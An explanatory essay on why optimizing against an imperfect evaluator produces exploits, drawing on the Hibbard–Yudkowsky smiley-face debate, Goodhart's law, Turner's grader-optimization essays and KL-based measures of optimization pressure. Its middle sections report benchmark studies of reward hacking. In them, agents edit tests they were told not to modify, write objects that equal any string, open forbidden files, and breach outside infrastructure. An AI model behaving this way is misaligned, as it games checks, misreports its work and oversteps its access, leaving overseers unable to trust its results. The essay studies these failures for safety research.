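# Why an optimizer needs one exploit while its evaluator needs full coverage

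## What the optimizer, the evaluator and an exploit are

Optimization against an evaluator is a way of finding good options when nobody can specify the best one in advance. An optimizer proposes options, an evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring option is chosen. Much of machine learning works this way. Developers of language models, for instance, train a model to produce answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. Human institutions do it too, as when a firm pays its programmers by the line of code or a regulator judges banks by a single ratio. The method works as long as the score tracks what people care about. Since at least 2006, writers on AI safety have argued that it becomes harder to trust as the search becomes stronger, because the optimizer needs to find only one bad option that the evaluator rates above all the good ones, while the evaluator has to avoid that mistake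 on every option the optimizer can reach.

### A classifier that scores lives

Suppose a ministry uses software to plan how to make people's lives go better. It collects a hundred thousand records, each covering ten years of one person's life: illnesses, work, income, friendships, sleep, and answers to surveys. Panels of readers rate each life for wellbeing from 0 to 100. Engineers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the panels' ratings, and check it on records outside its training data. A second program proposes how people's lives should go from here and works out the record that would result from each proposal. The classifier scores each of these records, and the ministry carries out the proposal with the highest score.

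The classifier is the *evaluator*, which assigns the score that the search raises. A set of software tests or a person marking essays can also be an evaluator. The second program is the *optimizer*, any process that picks options because an evaluator scores them highly. Even a program that drafts a thousand life plans at random and keeps the top-scoring one is an optimizer. Other examples are a planner that works decades ahead and reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts a system towards whatever behaviour has scored highly.

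The word "optimizer" does not imply a motive either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), describes an optimization process by the region of possible futures it steers towards. He points out that someone playing chess against a stronger opponent can predict who will win but not where the opponent will move. The ministry is in a similar position. Its engineers need a search because they cannot name the winning proposal beforehand, and for the same reason they cannot check the classifier on it beforehand.

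An option's *true value* is how good it is by the standard the makers wanted the evaluator to track, which here is how well a life goes for the person living it. The panels' ratings are evidence of true value, and the classifier's scores are predictions of those ratings, so errors can occur at either step.

The *reachable set* contains every option the optimizer could produce. For the ministry, this includes lives nobody has led, with drugs, routines or surroundings that appear in none of the records. The *reference distribution* is how often each option would occur without optimization. In the example, it is the mix of lives people lead when no software plans them. The hundred thousand records came from that mix, so the classifier's good results on fresh records show only that it does well on ordinary lives. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection by score moves outcomes away from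 the reference distribution, and it can be measured in bits.

### When an error becomes an exploit

An *exploit* is an option with low true value that scores higher than every good option available. Most errors are not exploits. In an example with four invented lives, a life counts as good if its true value is above 70 and bad if it is below 40.

| Life | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: steady work, close friends, good health | 90 | 88 |
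| B: contented solitude, of a kind the panels rarely saw | 92 | 55 |
| C: loneliness behind a full social calendar | 30 | 60 |
| D: permanent sedation, every survey answered "very satisfied" | 5 | 97 |

The optimizer picks D, which is an exploit. If D were unavailable, it would pick A, and the classifier's other two mistakes would do little harm. The classifier overrates C by 30 points but still scores it below A. It underrates B by 37 points, so people would get a life worth 90 instead of 92.

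The condition is easy to write down. Let V(x) be the true value of an option x, U(x) its score, and U\* the highest score of any good option within reach. A bad option b is an exploit when U(b) > U\*, or in terms of the error,

U(b) − V(b) > U\* − V(b).

The left side is how far the evaluator overrates b, and the right side is how far it would have to overrate b for b to tie with the best-scored good option. C would have to be overrated by 88 − 30 = 58 points to tie, but it is overrated by only 30. D would need 83 points and is overrated by 92, so it outscores every good option.

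Underrating good options can lower the bar, U\*, because U\* depends on how the evaluator scores them. If the classifier scored every good life within reach below 60, C would rank first with no change in its own score. But as long as it scores even one reachable good life at 88, mistakes like the one about B lose some value without producing an exploit.

Even if an evaluator is as likely to overrate options as to underrate them, the option it scores highest is disproportionately likely to be overrated. An optimizer that picks by score therefore tends to select the evaluator's overestimates, even if it isn't designed to exploit them. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on the problem, illustrates this with an auction. Every bidder estimates the value of an item worth $10, and each estimate is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The bids are accurate on average,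 but the winner probably guessed too high. Similarly, the more options an optimizer ranks, the more likely it is that the top one is overrated.

*Coverage* is the part of the reachable set on which the evaluator makes no error large enough to create an exploit. Lives A, B and C are within the classifier's coverage, even though it is badly wrong about two of them, and D is outside. Coverage therefore differs from accuracy. A classifier could score every life ten points off and still have full coverage, because ten points is too little to lift any bad life above a good one. Another could match the panels on all but one in a billion reachable lives and still lack full coverage, if it overrated that one by enough to create an exploit.

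### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The ministry's classifier resembles a design that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard seriously proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour led to it. Hibbard preferred this to fixed laws such as Asimov's three laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also noticed that a learned value could have a loophole, since a machine rewarded for average human happiness might act in ways that killed unhappy people.

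Yudkowsky made the proposal his example of a technical failure in the 2008 chapter, which he had circulated in draft two years earlier. He introduced it with a US Army story that he warned might be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. Researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone, and it then classified a hundred more correctly. When the Pentagon tested the network, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Similarly, a network that learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, Yudkowsky argued, a superintelligence with that network for its values might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

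Yudkowsky (2006) explained in his first email reply to Hibbard that, while the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that people like. Nobody corrects it about molecular smiley faces because it cannot make any yet. By the time it can, it is too late to correct it. The set of outcomes the system can reach has grown past the part that the evaluator gets right, while the evaluator has stayed the same.

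In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the scenario contradicts itself, because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be possible to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person does. He added that he had already replaced the hard-wired version with a 2004 design in which the machine would keep learning what happiness is, with the agreement of humans as the reinforcement.

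In his second reply, Yudkowsky (2006) separates two abilities that Hibbard had conflated: telling two things apart and classifying them. Any competent system can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but it may still classify both as smiles, and the pictures alone don't determine whether it will. If the training set has three smiles as positive examples and assorted dogs, cats and boats as negative ones, a rule that includes smiley faces fits the data as well as a rule that excludes them. *Magical Categories*, a later blog post by Yudkowsky, calculates how many concepts are possible. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and every way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, which makes 2^(2^65536) concepts. Any feasible training set is consistent with a vast number of these, so which one the system learns depends on the learning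 method.

This answers the charge of contradiction. The knowledge Hibbard had in mind belongs to the optimizer, but the evaluator produces the score. Even if the ministry's planning software contained a complete and correct account of what permanent sedation does to a person, life D would still score 97.

Hibbard made his best argument later, in his last long email of the exchange (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that people agree with one another about most classifications, and almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. A capable learner reinforced for agreeing with people will therefore learn to classify as they do wherever there is a consensus. This argument relies on an evaluator that improves along with the optimizer, so an objection to a frozen classifier does not refute it. Yudkowsky had tried to answer the 2004 design in advance with a similar exploit one level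 up, in which the machine could fill the world with tiny speakers chirping approval. Whether it would do so depends on how well the system recognises real agreement, and neither man offered experimental evidence on that. Hibbard did concede that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

The dispute continued after the emails, with Loosemore (2014) siding with Hibbard in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Loosemore argued that a truly intelligent machine would know its own reasoning to be fallible and would take its programmers' protests as evidence of a mistake. A machine might do this if its designers built it so that such protests changed what it pursued. Loosemore also quotes a more careful restatement from 2011, in which Yudkowsky wrote that even with a million training cases, one cannot simply assume that the simplest boundary around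 the positive examples excludes every smiley face an AI could engineer. This version of the argument requires only that the classifier have a gap somewhere, not that it be stupid, because the boundary must exclude every such face.

Better recognition of smiles would not remove a further problem. *Magical Categories* points out that even if Hibbard's classifier drew the line around human smiles exactly where Hibbard would, a powerful optimizer could fix real human faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce them. The classifier would identify the smiles correctly, but it would be a mistake to use them to stand for happiness. Life D, with its perfect survey answers, is the same sort of exploit.

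### Goodhart's law

Economists met a version of the problem earlier. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The popular wording of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions leave open why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

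- *Regressional*: the score is true value plus noise, so whoever selects the highest score selects lucky noise along with value.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into unusual territory, where the relationship that held between score and value among ordinary cases breaks down.
- *Causal*: somebody acts on the system to raise the score, and the action itself cuts the link with value, as when a teacher alters grades.
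- *Adversarial*: another agent with goals of its own responds to the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

The asymmetry between optimizer and evaluator mainly concerns the extremal variant. The classifier learned from ordinary lives, and the optimizer applies it to lives of a different kind. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "non-causal cobra effect" for cases where a regulator makes its own metric part of an agent's goal, and the agent's selection then produces extremal failures or worsens regressional ones. The ministry has done this with its planning software. Causal failure also becomes possible if the software can tamper with the records, because falsifying a record of a happy life is then another available option, and one that takes little effort.

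Regressional failure is often milder. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that if score and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, the option with the top score still has the highest expected value. That option is good, though less good than its score suggests. But noise alone can produce exploits when it is larger for some options than for others. In another of Arbital's examples, five options are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five more are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Each estimate is right on average, but one of the bad options gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten. A learned classifier is likely to have similarly uneven errors, small on lives that resemble its records and large on lives that do not.

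## The argument and its five premises

Whether an optimizer can exploit an evaluator depends on which of two statements is true. Let R be the reachable set, and let U\* again be the highest score of any good option in it. Leaving ties aside, the statements are:

- *Failure*: there is at least one bad option b in R for which U(b) > U\*.
- *Safety*: for every bad option b in R, U(b) < U\*.

The claims of failure and safety are negations of each other, so one must be true, but safety is harder to prove. A single example, such as life D, proves failure. To prove safety, the ministry's engineers would have to show that the classifier avoids this mistake on every life the planning software could propose, including kinds of life that nobody has imagined.

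Suppose each bad option independently has a one-in-a-million chance of outscoring all the good ones. With a million bad options in reach, the chance that none of them does is about 37%. With ten million, it is about one in 22,000. Real evaluators can do better than this because their errors are not independent. A classifier that scores one sedated life correctly will probably score similar ones correctly too, and a simple rule can be right about infinitely many cases at once. So the difference between "at least one" and "every" doesn't show by itself that failure is likely. For that, the argument needs five premises:

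1. The evaluator overrates some bad option.
2. It overrates that option by enough to put it above the best-scored good option.
3. The optimizer can reach the option.
4. The optimizer selects by score, and so finds it.
5. One such choice does serious harm before anyone corrects it.

Premise 2 includes premise 1, but separating them helps because it is much easier to find evidence that an evaluator makes errors than evidence that the errors are large enough.

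### An error in favour of a bad option

As Yudkowsky pointed out to Hibbard, any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learned evaluator can misjudge options unlike its examples. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that simple goals have this problem as well as complicated ones like human happiness. He imagines an AI that ranks every possible plan by how many diamonds it would produce. In one version, people with greatly enhanced abilities study each plan for 5,000 years and write down the number of diamonds. Turner expects at least one of so many plans to contain a sequence of actions that impairs those people's judgement, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. In another version, a program predicts the state of the world in a hundred years and counts the diamond crystals. The top-ranked plan is then likely to be one whose results the program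 predicts wrongly, or one that makes something the crystal detector mistakes for diamond. Turner expects the same problem with goals such as petting dogs or planting flowers.

These are thought experiments, and some evaluators do not have the problem they describe. One of Turner's correspondents proposed a rule that gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan, so it never overrates a plan. Turner accepted the example and narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. The narrower claim still covers the ministry's planning software.

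Hibbard raises a more promising objection, that the evaluator can keep learning. If the AI treats its score as an estimate of what people value, the estimate should improve as the AI learns more. Arbital replies by separating three quantities. V is what people truly value, T is the target as the designers formally defined it, and U is the AI's current estimate of T. Learning brings U closer to T, but it doesn't reduce any gap between T and V.

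Suppose the designers define human values, T, by some property of human brains. As long as the AI knows little about brains, it treats human behaviour as evidence about T, so it pays attention when somebody warns it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that T, as defined, is highest when people receive heroin. It is now certain about T, and somebody shouting "stop!" gives it no new evidence. The AI was cautious because it was uncertain about T, so its caution disappears as it becomes more capable.

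If designers made the AI's uncertainty permanent, so that no evidence could reduce it, the AI would not treat a shout of "stop!" as evidence either. And if the AI were uncertain enough to avoid every bad outcome, it might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe. Arbital's example assumes a mistaken definition and shows that learning cannot repair it. The example leaves open whether a correct definition is possible, as Hibbard hoped.

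### An error large enough to win

Arbital's smile example also suggests why the error might be large. If a machine made people truly happy, they would smile more than they do now, so this good outcome would score above average. But Arbital estimates that it would produce perhaps 10^−30 as many smiles as the machine could make with tiny artificial faces. When a score has no natural ceiling and good options reach only a small part of its range, a bad option can score far higher.

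The ministry's classifier caps scores at 100, and life A already gets 88, so an exploit can beat it by at most 12 points. Turner thinks some good plans might well reach the maximum of a capped score, but he expects many bad plans to reach it too. The evaluator would then give good and bad plans the same score, and the outcome would depend on how the optimizer breaks ties. Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which optimizing a score goes wrong.

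The best objection is that many errors do no damage, and that some even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this for policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model produces outputs according to its current probabilities. Training then makes outputs that scored above the current average more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest case they analyse, every output y has a number called its logit, which determines its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

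π(y) × (r(y) − average score),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and r(y) its score. An error therefore has little effect on an output that the model almost never produces. It also has little effect if the erroneous score is below the average, since training pushes that output down anyway, and this usually does no harm unless the output was one of the best. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign.

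The same formula explains how a scoring error can help. In one of their experiments, the best output has a true value of 1, a mediocre output has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the untrained model gives the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The average is then about −0.82. Under correct scoring, the mediocre output's logit rises at 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 and the best output's at 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018, about 89 times more slowly. The model soon produces almost only the mediocre output, and training nearly stops because so little variety is left. Shang and colleagues prove that the model can take arbitrarily long to find the best output if that output is rare enough at the start. If the evaluator wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the best output is the only one above average, so training moves the model toward it without first favoring the mediocre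 one.

A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it was trained to obey two instructions at once. When the model got half credit for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the one that was easier at the start. It could learn both when it got credit only for obeying both, although half credit worked better for some pairs of instructions.

This is a good reason not to judge an evaluator by counting its errors. In experiments with 13 scoring models, Shang and colleagues tried an accuracy measure that ignored likely benign errors. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

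Their work narrows premise 2 without refuting it. The first kind of harmful error they list is a bad output that outscores the best one, which is an exploit. They also identify a harmful error that is not an exploit. A bad output with a middling score can hold up training as the mediocre one does, even though it never gets the top score.

The protection that comes from rarity also weakens as training continues. Let ε be how far the trained model may differ from one trained on the true values. Shang and colleagues guarantee that it stays within ε if the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability of at most

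2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error, T is the length of training and B is the size of the largest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents an output. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about one in two million at T = 1 and one in fifty billion at T = 2. Real training may tolerate more than the proof requires. The analysis also assumes a single prompt, a very simple model and exact calculation of each update. A planner that compares options by score alone gets no such protection, because a life that almost nobody leads can still come first in its ranking.

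### An option within reach

An exploit does no harm if the optimizer cannot produce it. But the number of possible plans grows very quickly as plans get longer. If the ministry's software chose one of ten activities for each day of a year, it would have 10^365 plans to choose from.

Designers also tend to underestimate what their systems can reach. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes several cases from tests of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or command line. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, users found agents searching the project's version history for information about later versions of the code. The testing company Scale AI caught models looking up the answers to its test questions online. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%. The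 agents' tools made these shortcuts possible, though nobody had meant them to be part of the test.

A system with very few possible actions may have no exploit to find. Turner expects the problem to be "pretty tame" for such a system, but he thinks a system that can write three paragraphs of English already has enough freedom for serious exploits. Designers can also restrict the search, though this usually rules out some good options too.

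### Selection by score

Even if an exploit is within reach, something has to select it. Arbital observes that this doesn't require an optimizer to examine options one by one. Training in small steps toward a higher score is also a form of search, and it amplifies any upward errors in that score. Whether a trained agent then chooses its actions by score is a separate question, which researchers have tested.

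Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* around evaluators that are certainly wrong. They started from two collections of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects). Each task has a description of what the program should do and unit tests, which run the program and compare its results with expected ones. They used a language model to rewrite the tests so that they contradicted the description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require f(2) = 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test remains and a second one contradicts it.

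The agents could read and edit the test files, and they had up to ten attempts with feedback on LiveCodeBench tasks. They were told to follow the description, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests. Any pass is therefore an exploit, because the program gets a perfect score from the tests but violates its description. The design guarantees premises 1 to 3, so the pass rate measures how often an agent chooses by score.

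OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely on these conflicting tasks that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 successful cheats to classify. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

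The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instruction not to. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a type of object that counts as equal to every string. Other programs counted the tests' calls and returned a different answer on the second one.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving the models an explicit way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but affected Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

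*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of reward hacking in language models, leaves out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's own changes had broken their test files. Zhong and colleagues kept a rewritten test if both the original solution and an empty one failed it. Every solution fails a test file that does not run, so this check did not catch the broken files. The percentages are therefore approximate.

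It is also unclear what some of the passes mean. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent faced with obviously inconsistent tests may take them to be broken, repair them and say so. NIST holds that when the purpose is to measure ability, it doesn't matter whether the agent understood the rules, because a score obtained in an unintended way is misleading regardless. For the argument about optimizers, the difference between an open repair and an exploit does matter, because an agent that repairs a test openly gives its user the chance to object.

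Phan and colleagues therefore used tasks that look solvable and contain a clue to a forbidden shortcut, such as another candidate's answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and GPT-6 Sol at 72%. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look, and opened the file in its next step. On matched tasks, the earlier models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models and acted less often on the clues they found.

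*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Five of seven agents cheated more than half the time, and a prompt about valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

Agents therefore often choose by score, and the newer ones can be better at finding ways to do it. But GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% and the low rate for Claude Opus 5.5 show that how often agents do this varies with the agent and its instructions. Phan and colleagues also note that a low rate shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planned.

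### Agents that value diamonds and agents that value grades

Turner's case against premise 4 concerns what an agent is trying to achieve. In essays from 2022, he describes a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. Developers train the actor to propose plans with high grades. If the training works perfectly, the actor's goal is high grades, and diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting them. It would therefore prefer a plan that makes the grader predict an absurdly large number of diamonds to a plan that produces real ones. As the actor becomes more intelligent, it has a strong reason to study the grader and look for such plans. It can do so without tampering with anything, because the grader can be just a mathematical function that the actor uses to rank its own plans.

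Turner calls this *grader optimization*, and he thinks it would be hopeless for very capable systems. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that even a somewhat smarter grader would fail.

His alternative is an agent that values diamonds. He compares two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Their goals differ, but both would still make diamonds if they became vastly more intelligent. An AI that valued only a grader's verdict would not make them, even if the grader's idea of a diamond seemed closer to ours than either fanatic's.

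The agent that values diamonds also judges its plans, as a grader would, but Turner argues that it uses those judgements without aiming for high ones. He gives the example of Bill, whose diamonds have disappeared from his workshop. Bill considers calling the police and decides how long to think. He rates his ideas as he goes, but his goal is to get the diamonds back. A second Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to deceive himself. The first Bill wouldn't spend an hour looking for ideas that would fool him, because he would expect to end up with fewer diamonds.

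Such an agent can still make mistakes. In a parallel example, Turner describes a child who values working hard. A correspondent suggested that the child might read about neurosurgery, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claims that the child would not deliberately search for plans that look better than they are.

Turner's argument applies to what a trained agent pursues. Developers can still use a grader during training, because reward changes how an agent thinks without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. For example, a student may learn to enjoy mathematics from a teacher who gives marks, and come to care more about mathematics than about marks.

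Some critics replied that the search itself creates pressure to exploit the evaluator's errors, whatever the agent wants. Many game-playing systems use a network to estimate how good a situation is and a search procedure to look for the sequence of moves with the highest estimate. If the network overrates some situations, the search will tend to find them. Training corrects the errors that come up in training, but a new environment can expose others. One of Turner's defenders answered that a sufficiently reflective agent also decides how to plan. In training, it was rewarded for thinking about how diamonds form but not for thinking about gaps in its own idea of a diamond, so it has no particular reason to look for those gaps.

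That defence depends on an agent that directs its own thinking, so it doesn't help the ministry, whose software ranks lives solely by the classifier's score. Turner would agree, since he thinks an exhaustive search over plans can fail in the same way as grader optimization.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that an agent aimed at grades may trick its grader, but he denied that an agent with values of its own avoids the underlying risk. Developers must select very strongly to get a capable agent, and the selection can produce an agent slightly different from the one they intended, even if it isn't trying to fool anybody. Suppose that during training the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they mistake the picture for real diamonds. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or they may reward it for thinking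 about pretty, transparent rocks, which leads to diamonds in training, and the agent later fills the universe with clear quartz.

Shah made the same point about Turner's hardworking child. The mother might instead produce a child who values difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

Shah also questioned whether an agent that values diamonds would avoid probing the limits of its own concept of a diamond. Suppose it finds a cheaper manufacturing method that adds some impurities. Across huge fleets of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is enormous, so the agent has to work out how much impurity a diamond can contain and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency therefore also leads it to explore borderline cases of its concept.

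Another critic argued that the conflict between programmer and agent remains, and only seems to vanish if we leave the programmer out of the picture. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them. Where its understanding differs from the programmer's, the programmer sees an exploit in what the agent sees as a clever new way to make diamonds. This critic thought Turner's real objection was to simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of options.

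Turner conceded to this critic that his writing had been unclear, and he added a definition. An agent is doing grader optimization when the grader's output is the main or only thing it pursues. A person whose only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as most fun fits this definition, but a person who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun does not.

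Turner answered Shah that values need not be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. If an agent loses one of the influences that make it add diamonds to its plans, it adds fewer diamonds in the situations where that influence was active, but it does not start wanting a world without diamonds. Turner also points out that he cares about his brother, surely imperfectly, and does not expect that becoming far more intelligent would lead him to ruin his brother's life.

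Shah replied that he was worried about agents with a complete set of influences that all push hard in the wrong direction, not agents with missing pieces. An agent that values pictures of diamonds is one example. He also thought a grader could be imperfect and still robust enough, especially if it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

Turner has shown that premise 4 is not true of every agent that uses evaluations, and that it matters whether a system pursues high scores or merely learned from them. If it merely learned from them, the developers' grader only has to be reliable on the behaviour it scores during training, not on every plan that a more intelligent successor might invent. But Turner calls his account of an agent with the right values speculative, and he offers no experiment in which training produced such an agent.

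Shah has shown that errors in the training evaluator can survive as errors in the agent's values. The agent then plans by those values, and from the developers' point of view they are a new evaluator that may lack coverage. He has not shown that this is as common or as harmful as an agent deliberately searching for errors. He thought it wasn't obvious which approach works better in practice.

The benchmarks do not resolve this question either, because an agent that cheats on a test might want a high score, or it might have understood its task as "pass the tests".

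### Harm before correction

Even when an optimizer chooses an exploit, the loss may be small. Turner gives the example of choosing among three research projects. If he is grumpy while considering the best one, he may choose another. He loses something, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

Suppose one in a hundred of the ministry's top-scoring proposals is an exploit like life D. If the ministry tries a thousand proposals, each on one volunteer for a month, it should expect ten people to have a very bad month. After each trial, the engineers can restore the person's old life and correct the classifier. But if the ministry permanently applies a single proposal to fifty million people, it has a 1% chance of ruining all their lives. The expected number of people harmed per proposal is much larger, and the engineers learn of the flaw only when they can no longer undo the damage. If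 the ministry made a hundred such irreversible choices, each with an independent 1% risk, its chance of avoiding every exploit would be only about 37%.

Both kinds of outcome have occurred with AI agents. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic noticed its agents had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and rolled the training run back to an earlier version of the model. They also describe an OpenAI evaluation in which agents compromised research infrastructure and then breached another company, Hugging Face, with reward gaming as a contributing factor. OpenAI could stop the agents but not undo the breach.

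The best objection to premise 5 is that most decisions are like the trial with volunteers. People can introduce systems gradually, watch the results and repair any flaws. This works only if somebody notices the flaws. The people living life D would answer every survey with "very satisfied", so if the ministry monitored its trial with the same records, the exploit would look like the trial's greatest success and the engineers would have no reason to stop. To discover the mistake, they would need evidence that the classifier does not use, such as a visit to one of the volunteers.

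## How optimization pressure is measured in bits

A life like D, permanently sedated and "very satisfied", rarely occurs unless somebody plans it. Whether an optimizer finds such a life depends on how rare it is and how hard the optimizer searches. Measuring both in bits lets us compare an optimizer with an auditor, somebody who tests the evaluator for exploits in advance.

### How surprising the outcome would be

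Yudkowsky proposed the scale in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that the optimizer achieved and ask how likely an outcome at least that good would have been without optimization. The optimization power is then

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good) bits,

where P is a probability under the reference distribution. If eight outcomes are equally likely and the optimizer gets the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so P is 1/4 and the optimizer has exerted 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target. An outcome in the top millionth takes about 20 bits.

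"At least as good" means at least as good by the optimizer's own ranking. The ministry's software ranks plans by the classifier's score, so a plan that takes 20 bits of pressure to find can still ruin the life of the person who follows it.

The same formula shows how much pressure it takes to reach an exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a language model. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. A flawed reward scores them 0.62 and 0.48, in the right order, so it seems to work. The third answer appears 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but the reward scores it highest, at 0.64. Reaching it takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

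### KL divergence and best-of-n

Yudkowsky's formula describes a single outcome. Most optimizers involve some chance and produce different outcomes on different runs, so researchers usually compare whole distributions instead. Let q(x) be the probability of option x in the reference distribution and p(x) its probability after optimization. The KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

To measure optimization pressure, we take the logarithm of the factor by which optimization changed each option's probability, and average it over the options the optimizer now produces. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and natural logarithms give nats.

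Suppose half the population lives in towns and half in the country, and the ministry's software plans only country lives but keeps their relative frequencies the same. Each country life becomes twice as likely, so the KL divergence is 1 bit. The divergence is asymmetric. Swapping p and q makes it infinite, because the reference distribution contains town lives and the software never produces any.

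KL(p‖q) is infinite if the optimizer produces something with zero probability in the reference distribution. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this case rarely fits language models. They normally give every possible text some probability, but it can be so small that no feasible number of samples would produce the text.

For best-of-n, which draws n options from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

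1. Replace each option's score by u, the share of the reference distribution that scores lower. If no two options tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw.
3. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the winners.
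4. For the winners, ln u averages −1/n.

The result is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails. As n grows, best-of-n returns heads almost every time, but this at most doubles the probability of heads, so the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

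Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact when no two options share a score and the scores are continuously distributed. Otherwise, under fairly mild conditions, it is an upper bound. The bound is close when the same option is unlikely to appear twice in n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most common option. If no option is likelier than one in a billion, the error at n = 1,024 is at most about 0.002 nats. The ministry's ten-year records are detailed enough that they would hardly ever repeat, so the formula should be accurate for them.

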